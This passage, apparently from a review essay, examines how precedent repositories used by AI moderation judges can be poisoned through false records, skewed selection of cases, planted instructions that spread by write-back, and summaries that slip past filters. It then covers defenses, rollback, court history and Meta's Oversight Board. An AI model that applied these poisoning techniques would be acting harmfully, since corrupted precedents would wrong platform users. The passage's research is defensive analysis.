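*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) simulates attacks on a system that uses precedents but no AI judge. On the social network X, users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Laprevotte's rule publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X published earlier. It blocks a new note whose ratings are no stronger on any measure than those of a rejected note. In the simulation, adding this rule to X's system cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it raised the share of their targets that five such accounts could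 get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

These attackers rated new notes but did not alter the precedents. Laprevotte's guarantees depend on the assumption that nobody tampers with the list of past decisions. Judging from the rule's structure, five planted acceptances with weak ratings could help many other weak notes qualify, and one planted rejection with strong ratings could block every weaker note. Requiring more precedents would make planted acceptances less useful but would also let fewer notes qualify. Raising the number from five to 50 reduced the notes that the rule added to X's own from 35,945 to 13,632, with almost no change in their quality.

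### False records, false evidence and false scope

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of corrupting the process by which agents turn past experiences into stored policies, using six models. It measured the effect only on questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with a clean memory. The table shows how often models with corrupted memory gave the attacker's answer to multiple-choice questions.

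| What changes | Equivalent in a precedent repository | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A wrong record, such as the landlord case marked "keep" | 20–91% |
| Evidence | A decision on fabricated facts | 19–79% |
| Scope | A holding applied too widely | 47–71% |
| Selection | True cases, but a one-sided choice of them | 52–84% |
| Order | A holding that depends on the order in which the model read the cases | 37–95% |

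The average over the five ranged from 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models answered in their own words, the range was 49.0% to 87.1%. These figures measure how models behave once someone has corrupted the memory, not how easily an attacker could corrupt it. The scenarios were synthetic.

False scope is especially troubling because it requires no false record. Ten correct removals could produce the overbroad holding that a complaint naming an individual is harassment, if each removed post also contained a private phone number. Sonnet 5 resisted false content and false evidence about four times out of five, but resisted false scope only about half the time. Testing the holding on familiar cases would not expose the problem. With the corrupted memory, Sonnet 5 behaved correctly on every question within the policy's original scope, but on only 52.0% of those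 outside it.

A one-sided selection of true cases can also mislead. When Pan and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 all the available experiences instead of the attacker's selection, its share of correct answers rose from 47.6% to 93.7%. Part of the improvement may come from having more evidence. A repository could become one-sided if someone deleted its exceptions, or if landlords appealed far more often than tenants.

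Fabricated evidence can do more harm to later cases when it supports a general claim than when it supports a fact about one case. Suppose a landlord forges a screenshot to show that a tenant published his phone number. Removing the post wrongs the tenant, but the record may still be a sound precedent for posts that really do publish a number. Now suppose the restaurant owner forges threats to show that "let him know what you think" leads readers to threaten people. If the judge's reasons repeat that claim, a later judge may use it against users who have never heard of the restaurant. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of general claims in a record.

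### How far one planted entry spreads

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a planted instruction through 155 sequences of tasks, using five memory systems. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, encountered the instruction once, in something it read during a task, and then went on to ordinary tasks. In the 93 sequences that stayed within one area of work, such as banking, a plain instruction influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. After another model had refined the instruction, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

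The agents also made new copies of the planted material. With the refined instruction, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted material drew on entries the agent had written or rewritten since the attack. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like established precedent. Write-back could have the same effect in a repository by storing decisions that relied on one false case and seem to confirm it.

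The attack was weaker when the agents began with about 48 earlier conversations in memory. The instruction then influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, although with one memory system it still affected 45% of sequences at least once. This offers limited reassurance for a large repository, because a false case competes only with cases that resemble it. A library of 40,000 cases may provide little protection if only three are of the relevant kind. Also, the planted text was an instruction to act, which a model may treat differently from a past decision.

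### What screening and source ranking protect

A plain false statement can be harder to spot in a stored record than an instruction, which looks out of place there. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account, on Aegis, an agent memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. Adding 360 false entries, 1.2% of the store, lowered accuracy on 120 questions from 85.0% to 30.0%.

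Aegis screens each entry before storing it. The screening caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that a better content filter would not solve this, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. The same applies to the record "Post names a restaurant owner; removed", which can't be checked without knowing how the platform decided that case, or how it should have.

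Screening can also flag harmless text. Two widely used kinds of detector flagged 42.8% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, compared with 3.5% for the full Aegis screening. A moderation repository necessarily contains a lot of abusive and manipulative text, so an overly sensitive screener might reject cases that the judge needs.

Aegis also ranks entries by their source. Leaving out terms that don't matter here, the score is

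score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Trust is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. An untrusted entry therefore outranks an internal one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 wₜ / wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weights on trust and similarity. At the default weights (wₜ = 0.15, wₛ = 0.60), this margin is 0.175. The false statements repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the default ranking barely helped. Karunanidhi then raised wₜ to 0.35 and lowered wₛ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544.

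| Test | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False entries are the only untrusted ones | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Many harmless entries are untrusted too | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the correct evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% figure makes the defense look better than it is, because the harmless untrusted entries never contained the answer, and excluding them removed distractions. The last row shows that the defense can do harm even when nobody is attacking, since source ranking had excluded every piece of correct evidence. In a precedent repository, cases that began as user complaints might get a low trust score, but a platform learns from those cases that it has been misreading a rule. Excluding them would preserve the existing interpretation even if it was wrong.

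Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, so that those entries don't dominate the results but aren't excluded either. Nobody has tested this yet.

### Summaries that pass a safety check

A filter can also approve a summary that still carries the influence of material the summary left out. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 pairs of simulated online discussions that differed only in whether the first participant was hostile. GPT-4o-mini kept a running summary, which later participants read along with the message they were answering. A toxicity classifier scored every summary below 0.5, its threshold for toxic text, but later replies had an average toxicity of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one.

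Some of this difference came from the messages themselves, but a gap of 0.097 remained when participants saw only the summary. Rewriting toxic messages before the model summarized them reduced the original gap from 0.140 to 0.0006, while rewriting the finished summaries reduced it only to 0.086. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the gap was 0.015 before any cleanup.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues studied tone rather than rulings, but a case summary could carry bias in a similar way. Suppose a landlord's appeal calls the tenant "a known harasser" without evidence. The summary might say the tenant "has a history of conflict", which a toxicity filter would miss. Removing unsupported claims before the model writes the summary would be safer, and keeping the original material would let a reviewer check the summary against it.

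### Defenses for a precedent repository

Authenticated authorship means the system can verify who wrote each record and whether anyone has changed it. It would expose an intruder who altered the landlord case, and it makes harmful records easier to remove. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and seven ways of recovering from them. Purging entries from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a measure of how well a method removes harmful entries, keeps useful ones and prevents the harmful ones from returning. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

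However, a reviewer can sign a decision in good faith that is based on a forged screenshot. Source labels can also get lost. Karunanidhi cites work by Yedidel Louck on how an agent's own summary can make an untrusted claim look trustworthy. A holding should therefore keep the source labels of all the cases behind it, and a platform could trust the holding no more than the least trusted of those cases.

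Human approval can catch some of what authentication misses, but people can't examine every case closely. A platform could estimate each case's influence by counting how many recent decisions would change without it, and have people approve the most influential cases. These reviewers would need to check the evidence as well as the outcome. They should also test a holding on cases unlike those it came from, since an error in its stated scope shows up only in such cases.

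Voting systems need a limit on near-identical cases. If nine of 16 voting precedents in CaseLaw are copies of one false case and the other seven are sound, the copies win 9 to 7. If all the copies share a single vote, they lose 7 to 1. The limit has to apply during retrieval, because otherwise the copies take places that other cases could have filled. An attacker could vary the copies enough to avoid the limit, so a platform might also cap the votes of cases that came from the same account. Both limits would sometimes discount honest decisions that support one another.

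An audit that flips the recorded outcomes measures how much damage false outcomes could do, but it doesn't identify which stored outcomes are false. A reassuring result can also be imprecise. Yao and colleagues' 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 still allowed a shift of up to 10.4 points toward the flipped outcomes. Flipping one case at a time would help identify the influential ones. Even if flipping outcomes caused no shift, a model could still be vulnerable to poisoning. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol respond strongly to the facts of past cases, so someone could steer them with invented cases whose outcomes were all correct. The audit should therefore also remove cases and check whether decisions change.

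### Reversing decisions that relied on a corrupted case

Deleting a corrupted case mainly helps with future decisions. In *MemPoison* (2026), over 90% of corrupted answers returned to normal when the researchers deleted the harmful entry and reran the same queries. But a platform doesn't automatically rerun its earlier decisions, so if a false precedent led the judge to remove 300 reviews, those reviews stay offline after the platform deletes the precedent. With write-back, the 300 decisions are also stored as precedents for similar removals. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that deleted material can also return through summaries, search indexes and copies.

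The simplest remedy is rollback, which restores the repository to a version saved before the attack. This removes everything that came from the false case, but also every sound decision made since the attack, and it works only if the platform knows when the corruption began. Rollback also leaves the 300 reviews offline. Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agent memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback and that none reported how well recovery worked after corruption.

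*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) has since tested a more selective method. The method uses the agent's logs to trace which claims, actions and new memories depended on a faulty entry. It keeps those that have independent support, deactivates the rest, and repeats only the affected work that matters for the answer. In 150 test cases, it corrected 85.3% of the answers, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also kept every sound memory, but errors recurred at a rate of 26.6%, which was higher than with that alternative.

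Tracing a corrupted case's influence depends on a log of the cases the judge read for each decision, since the judge's explanation may leave out a case that influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording why an entry was invalidated, which later claims and actions the entry affected, and how those were repaired.

With a voting system, the platform can rerun each affected decision exactly, using the library as it stood at the time, minus the false case. If a 5–2 vote to remove a review becomes 4–2, the removal stands. If the outcome changes, the platform has to correct that record too, then rerun any later decisions that counted it as a vote. Decisions by a language model are harder to check because its answers vary between runs. The platform would have to repeat each decision several times or send it to a person. It would also have to check the reasons when the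 outcome stayed the same, as it would after a policy change.

After correcting a false precedent, the platform can restore a review it wrongly removed or pay a refund it wrongly refused. But perhaps it should let some decisions stand. If the false precedent led it to refund a customer who had nothing to do with the attack, taking the money back would make that customer pay for the platform's security failure.

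## Long-run evidence from courts and platforms

The write-back experiments by Chen and colleagues ran for 150 steps, too few to include a change of policy or staff. Courts have decided by precedent for centuries, and Meta's Oversight Board has done so since 2020. Their records can show whether interpretation settles over time and how long individual decisions stay in use.

We can't tell from court histories how quickly an AI judge would drift. American state appeals courts took 36 years to decide 461 disputes about one of the rules discussed below, while a large platform might face that many similar posts in a day. Changes caused by one decision building on another could therefore happen much faster on a platform, but new laws and technology wouldn't arrive any sooner. Courts also have many judges, hear both sides, and mostly see disputes that somebody thought worth appealing. Most of the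 law described here had no fixed text to drift from, as in Levi's example.

### From mislabeled poison to a car wheel

Levi's example, the liability of manufacturers in New York, shows how much a rule can change without anyone overruling a case. The line of cases began with *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). A seller of medicines had labeled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion, a mild remedy. The jar passed through two druggists before it reached Mary Ann Thomas, who became seriously ill. A careless seller was normally liable only to the person who bought from him, but the court made an exception because the mistake put human life in imminent danger.

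| Case | Product | Manufacturer or seller liable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) | Mislabeled poison | Yes | The mistake put life in imminent danger |
| *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) | Wheel for a circular saw | No | A wheel is not dangerous by nature, as poison is |
| *Losee v. Clute* (1873) | Steam boiler | No | The buyer had tested and accepted the boiler |
| *Devlin v. Smith* (1882) | Scaffold | Yes | A badly built scaffold endangers the workers on it |
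| *Statler v. Ray* (1909) | Coffee urn | Yes | A badly made urn is dangerous when heated |
| *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) | Car wheel | Yes | A car is dangerous if its maker is careless |

Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Cardozo, writing for the court, held that a product counts as dangerous if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made. That covers many products that are harmless when made properly. Cardozo did not overrule the two cases that had gone the other way. He pointed out that the buyer in the saw case had known about the defect and that the saw's wheel had lasted five years, and he confined the boiler case to its special facts. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, objecting that the decision went further than any the court had approved before.

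In the terms of the reason model, the factor "dangerous article" kept its name while its definition widened. A check for contradictions between stored outcomes would not have caught this, because every case that didn't fit had been distinguished. Deciding the old cases again under the new definition might have helped. A steam boiler is clearly dangerous if its maker is careless, so the 1873 outcome would look doubtful by 1916. A platform could run the same test on an AI judge by having it re-decide a fixed set of old cases every few months, without showing it the recorded outcomes. If many outcomes change while the rule's text stays the same, the interpretation has changed, though the test doesn't show whether the new interpretation is better.

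### State courts and the economic loss rule

Levi chose a line of cases with a clear ending. A fairer test of whether precedent settles the law takes one rule and collects every decision about it, including those that led nowhere. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, did this for a rule that limits the kind of liability MacPherson had won. (This Posner is Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, and not the Eric Posner who tested GPT-4o.)

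In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a truck with defective brakes overturned, but its owner, unlike MacPherson, was unhurt, and nothing else was damaged. California's Supreme Court held that he could recover his repair costs and lost profits only under the truck's warranty. Under this principle, called the economic loss rule, someone who loses only money must usually rely on a contract and can't sue in tort, the part of law that covers negligence and other wrongs. If a builder installs windows badly and rain gets in, the homeowner can sue in tort for ruined furniture but not for the cost of refitting the windows.

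Niblett and colleagues searched a legal database for state appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 that discussed the rule in construction disputes. They chose construction because the industry changed little in that period and works much the same way everywhere, so the courts had no obvious need for different rules. They read all 461 decisions and recorded whether the court had applied the rule or made an exception.

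Courts almost everywhere accept some exceptions, such as fraud. Niblett and colleagues called an exception idiosyncratic if other courts had rejected it in similar cases. Colorado, for instance, lets homeowners sue a builder in tort for purely financial loss, while Utah does not.

| What the court did | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the economic loss rule | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognized exception | 114 | 25% |
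| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

If the courts were converging on one version of the rule, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer. They did for about 25 years, falling to roughly 10% of cases in the mid-1990s, but then became more common again. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. This is the paper's most useful finding for anyone monitoring an AI judge, because even 25 years or so of growing agreement did not mean that the rule had settled.

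The evidence for the later rise comes from few cases. Between 1995 and 2005, the upward trend in idiosyncratic exceptions narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It became significant when Niblett and colleagues also counted decisions in which the court accepted such an exception as valid but found that it didn't fit the facts. The dividing year also follows the turn in the data, which makes a trend easier to find. But the claim that the law had not settled by 2005 doesn't depend on the exact size of the rise, because courts were still contradicting one another after 35 years.

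Niblett and colleagues considered several explanations. Lawyers did adapt to the precedents, with plaintiffs alleging fraud more often as negligence claims failed more often. This helps to explain the growth of recognized exceptions, but not the idiosyncratic ones, because other courts had already considered and rejected most of them. Sympathy for the weaker side may have contributed. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.6% of cases in which a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, compared with 7.4% when both sides were strong. But the share was also 17.6% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, though there were only 34 such cases.

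The main mechanism was distinguishing, in which courts found differences between the new case and the old ones and built exceptions on them. Shleifer's earlier model with Gennaioli had predicted that distinguishing would improve the law on average, but a paper he later co-wrote found little sign of improvement here. The two results can be reconciled, since the model doesn't imply full convergence and the courts may have been responding to facts that the coding left out. Niblett and colleagues say they can't rule out the second possibility but think it unlikely, partly because judges dissented in 19% of the cases with idiosyncratic exceptions and in only 9% of those with recognized ones.

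### Experience and the limits of persuasion

New York courts made exceptions of some kind in 16% of their cases, compared with 53% in California. The share was falling over time in California and rising in Florida. Niblett and colleagues found no link between these differences and a state's economic growth, its method of choosing judges, or the judges' politics.

States with more experience made idiosyncratic exceptions less often. The five states with the most cases made them in 14 of 213 disputes (7%), compared with 43 of 248 (17%) in all the other states together. Within states that heard more than ten cases, the first ten decisions were also more likely to contain such exceptions than later ones. This supports concentrating human review on the first few cases of each new kind, as the write-back experiments also suggested. But experience alone did not prevent these exceptions. After 1997,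 76% of the cases containing them came from states that had decided ten or more cases.

One state's courts do not bind another's, so the differences between states are better evidence of what would happen if several platforms, or several separately run AI judges, interpreted the same rule. A platform with one appeals team is more like a single state. Niblett and colleagues accept that the law may have been settled within some states, but in others it was not. In 1999, for example, Florida's Supreme Court let a home buyer sue an engineer for failing to find structural defects, although earlier Florida decisions had recognized no such duty.

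The US Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in *East River* (1986), a shipping case that did not bind state courts. State courts that cited it denied recovery 76% of the time, compared with 63% for later decisions that did not cite it. The difference could reflect influence, but a court that had already decided to deny recovery would also have good reason to cite a famous case that supported it. The decision had no detectable effect on how fast the states converged, and they cited it less often over time. Like GPT-4o, human judges may tend to mention precedents that did not change their decisions.

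The disagreement outlasted the period of the study. Farnsworth, in *The Economic Loss Rule*, calls the rule's development both the most important and the most confusing in a generation of American tort law, with boundaries that differ from state to state. After several decades of precedent, part of the remedy was to write the rule more clearly. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out to give it a clear meaning in one of its Restatements, which summarize the law in numbered sections.

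### How quickly precedents lose citations

Precedents can also fall out of use without anyone rejecting them. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, measured how often the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts cited Supreme Court decisions as those decisions aged. Their data covered the 1946 to 2004 terms, a total of 6,299 decisions according to Lee Epstein's review in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell.

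Citations fell by 65% at the Supreme Court and 72% at the appeals courts over a decision's first ten years. By the twentieth year they had fallen by 81% and 85%, so in both cases they dropped by about 46% from their year-ten level during the second decade.

| Decade of a precedent's life | Fall in citations by the Supreme Court | Fall in citations by the appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 72% |
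| Second (calculated from the totals) | about 46% | about 46% |
| Fifth | 11% | 30% |

Citations to a precedent decline more slowly as it ages. A Supreme Court precedent that judges still cite after 40 years is likely to be cited nearly as often ten years later. A repository that reduced the weight of every case by 65% per decade would cut that precedent from 1.5% of its original weight to about 0.5% over the same ten years. If a platform discounts old cases at all, it should discount them less steeply as they age.

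It is hard to predict which cases courts will keep citing. Black and Spriggs tested the factors usually thought to matter and found that few had much effect. Decisions about the Constitution lost citations at nearly the same rate as decisions about statutes, and the political distance between the justices who made a decision and those now on the court made almost no difference. Precedents that the court had interpreted often, or that were central to the citation network, lasted somewhat longer, but that advantage mostly disappeared after about a decade.

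Courts may also cite a case less often even though it is still correct, because a newer decision states the same point more conveniently or because the point is so well settled that nobody disputes it in court. For a precedent repository, a decline in retrieval is at most a reason to look at a case again.

### Case databases and AI in adjudication

In February 2024 China's Supreme People's Court opened the People's Court Case Database, a national collection of cases that it has reviewed and selected. Judges must search the database when they hear a case and consider similar cases they find there. They may draw on a stored case's reasoning, but a judgment must rest on legislation and official interpretations of it. The court can also remove a case, for instance when a new law contradicts it, instead of leaving it to be gradually neglected.

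This is close to the design in which precedents supplement written rules that take priority. It adds two features that most of the AI systems described so far lack: central approval before a case enters and a procedure for removing it. A duty to search doesn't ensure consistency, because a judge can find the right case and distinguish it badly, or describe the dispute in words that bring up a more convenient one. A researcher who wanted to know whether the database has made Chinese judgments more consistent would have to compare similar disputes decided before and after 2024, and separate the database's effect from those of earlier efforts to make courts treat like cases alike.

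The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It started with construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. The association developed it using more than 1,500 past construction awards, and a human arbitrator reviews each decision before issuing it.

If the past awards influence the system only through its training, they are not precedents in the sense used here. A losing party can't argue that its case differs from an award that nobody cites, and the association can't overrule one by editing a record. The human review is a real safeguard, but arbitrators who read a draft first may accept it too readily because of anchoring. Approval rates would therefore be a poor measure of drift. It would be better to have some arbitrators decide a sample of the disputes each year without seeing the drafts.

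### How far an Oversight Board decision reaches

Meta's Oversight Board is the social media institution that most resembles a court of precedent, and it treats its earlier decisions as persuasive. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), every draft decision normally goes to the whole board before publication, which gives members a chance to notice conflicts with earlier decisions. A majority can then send the case to a new panel. The charter also lets Meta ask the board to clarify an old decision, but it has no procedure for marking one as overruled.

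Meta, by contrast, must carry out the board's decision on the particular post, unless doing so could break the law. The 2025 bylaws give it seven days (Oversight Board, 2025). Meta must also look for "identical content with parallel context" and act on that too, if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. In separate but similar contexts, the board's decisions only inform Meta when it refines its policies.

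According to Meta, staff use the decision to define what counts as identical, such as another post with the same image, and then what counts as parallel context, such as the same sentiment. An operations team works out how to apply the decision to the matching posts. Meta's systems miss some similar posts because they don't resemble the original closely enough.

Suppose the board ordered Meta to remove the landlord post. Meta would search for other copies of the same screenshot with the phone number and the invitation to call. It might leave up a copy whose author was criticizing the original post, because the context differs. The decision would not apply to the restaurant post, which shows a different message about a different person. A judge who reasoned by precedent would at least have to compare the two. Meta's procedure limits drift because a decision can't spread by loose analogy, but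 it also means that a decision settles very few later cases by itself.

Most of the board's wider influence comes through recommendations, which do not bind Meta. For example, Meta once removed nearly all posts that used "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", to refer to people it had designated as dangerous. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the end of this blanket ban among the changes Meta has made. The board's interpretation became part of the rules that every moderator could apply, rather than a precedent for moderators to extend.

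### What the compliance records measure

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it had committed to implement 80% of them or to explore whether it could, though a commitment to explore is much weaker than one to implement. The board's annual report shows a rising trend in recommendations that published information confirms Meta had fully or partly implemented.

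*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes more specific notices for users whose posts Meta restricts after a government complains that they are illegal. Over one year, the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

None of these figures measures whether precedent works. Whether a company adopts the board's recommendations doesn't show whether it applies each decision consistently to similar posts. Measuring consistency would require knowing how many posts matched each board decision, how many of those Meta found, and what it did with them. When the first decisions came out, Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021) did not yet include the number of posts affected, because the company was still reviewing them.

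Meta's accuracy figures have a different problem. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which a user whose post was removed would want to know.

An error rate also cannot detect drift if the people who check the decisions drift too. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that involved adult nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, though the content may hardly have changed. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled the samples. Meta plans to use AI for this measurement in future reports. If similar models both enforce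 a rule and label the samples, a misreading they share would not show up as an error. A fixed set of old posts labeled by the people who wrote the rule would be a better check.

### Meta's shift to language models

This matters more now that Meta is replacing human reviewers. In March 2026 it announced it would use more advanced AI for enforcement. The Financial Times reported that by June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), an article from the technology channel of the Chinese news site iFeng. For some types of content, human review could fall by more than 90%.

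The same report noted that people usually handled appeals. A month later, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who had lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to another AI system. Such an appeal offers little protection if both systems misread the rule the same way. The Oversight Board has begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts, so some of these decisions may get independent scrutiny.

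In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes their complaints that the AI systems missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams had lost half their members. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

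Both accounts could be true. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes, 90 in clear cases and 10 in close calls, an AI system that made 67 mistakes in clear cases and 20 in close calls would make 13% fewer overall but twice as many in close calls. Employees who deal with difficult complaints would mostly see mistakes in close calls. Meta's average doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake, and the employees' accounts can't show how common the failures are.

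The staff cuts could also affect future precedents, whether or not Meta's models retrieve any. A platform that lets its reviewers go saves money immediately but loses the people who could label cases, check the AI judge's decisions before they are stored, and rule with some authority on new kinds of close cases.

### Detailed rules, loose enforcement

*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models change the kind of law a platform applies. Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Facebook's hate speech policy has become increasingly like a set of rules, but the paper finds that AI enforcement of it seems to work like a standard, so the published text misleads users about how the platform will decide.

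They also describe the models as operating through "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that nobody wrote and that ordinary oversight can't reach. This is compatible with the idea of a loose standard, because a model can respond to countless small differences between posts, each in a regular way, and its decisions will still look like case-by-case judgment to anyone who has only the policy to go by. DeepSeek's shifting verdicts on the same hot-water complaint may be an example.

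Keydar and colleagues base their argument on a case study of one company's policy and practice, and they make the claim about enforcement cautiously. If they are right, their claim strengthens one argument for precedent repositories. A stored case is also a very narrow rule, but a person can read, dispute and overrule it. A repository would expose only part of what the model does, though, because the model would still apply its own unwritten rules when deciding which cases were similar.

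The Oversight Board may soon be able to test some of this. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced in October that the board was preparing guidance for the whole industry. The board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system and has asked the public how companies should test and audit such systems and when they should pass a case to a person. It has not yet published its findings.

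The board already has good material for an audit, because it has published reasoned decisions on cases that were hard enough to reach it. It could give Meta's system new posts that resemble those cases, change the fact that decided each one, and see whether the outcome changes. The posts would have to be new because the published decisions may be in a model's training data, and the model could simply reproduce their outcomes. Rerunning the same posts after every model update would give Meta a record of how its interpretation changes over several years.
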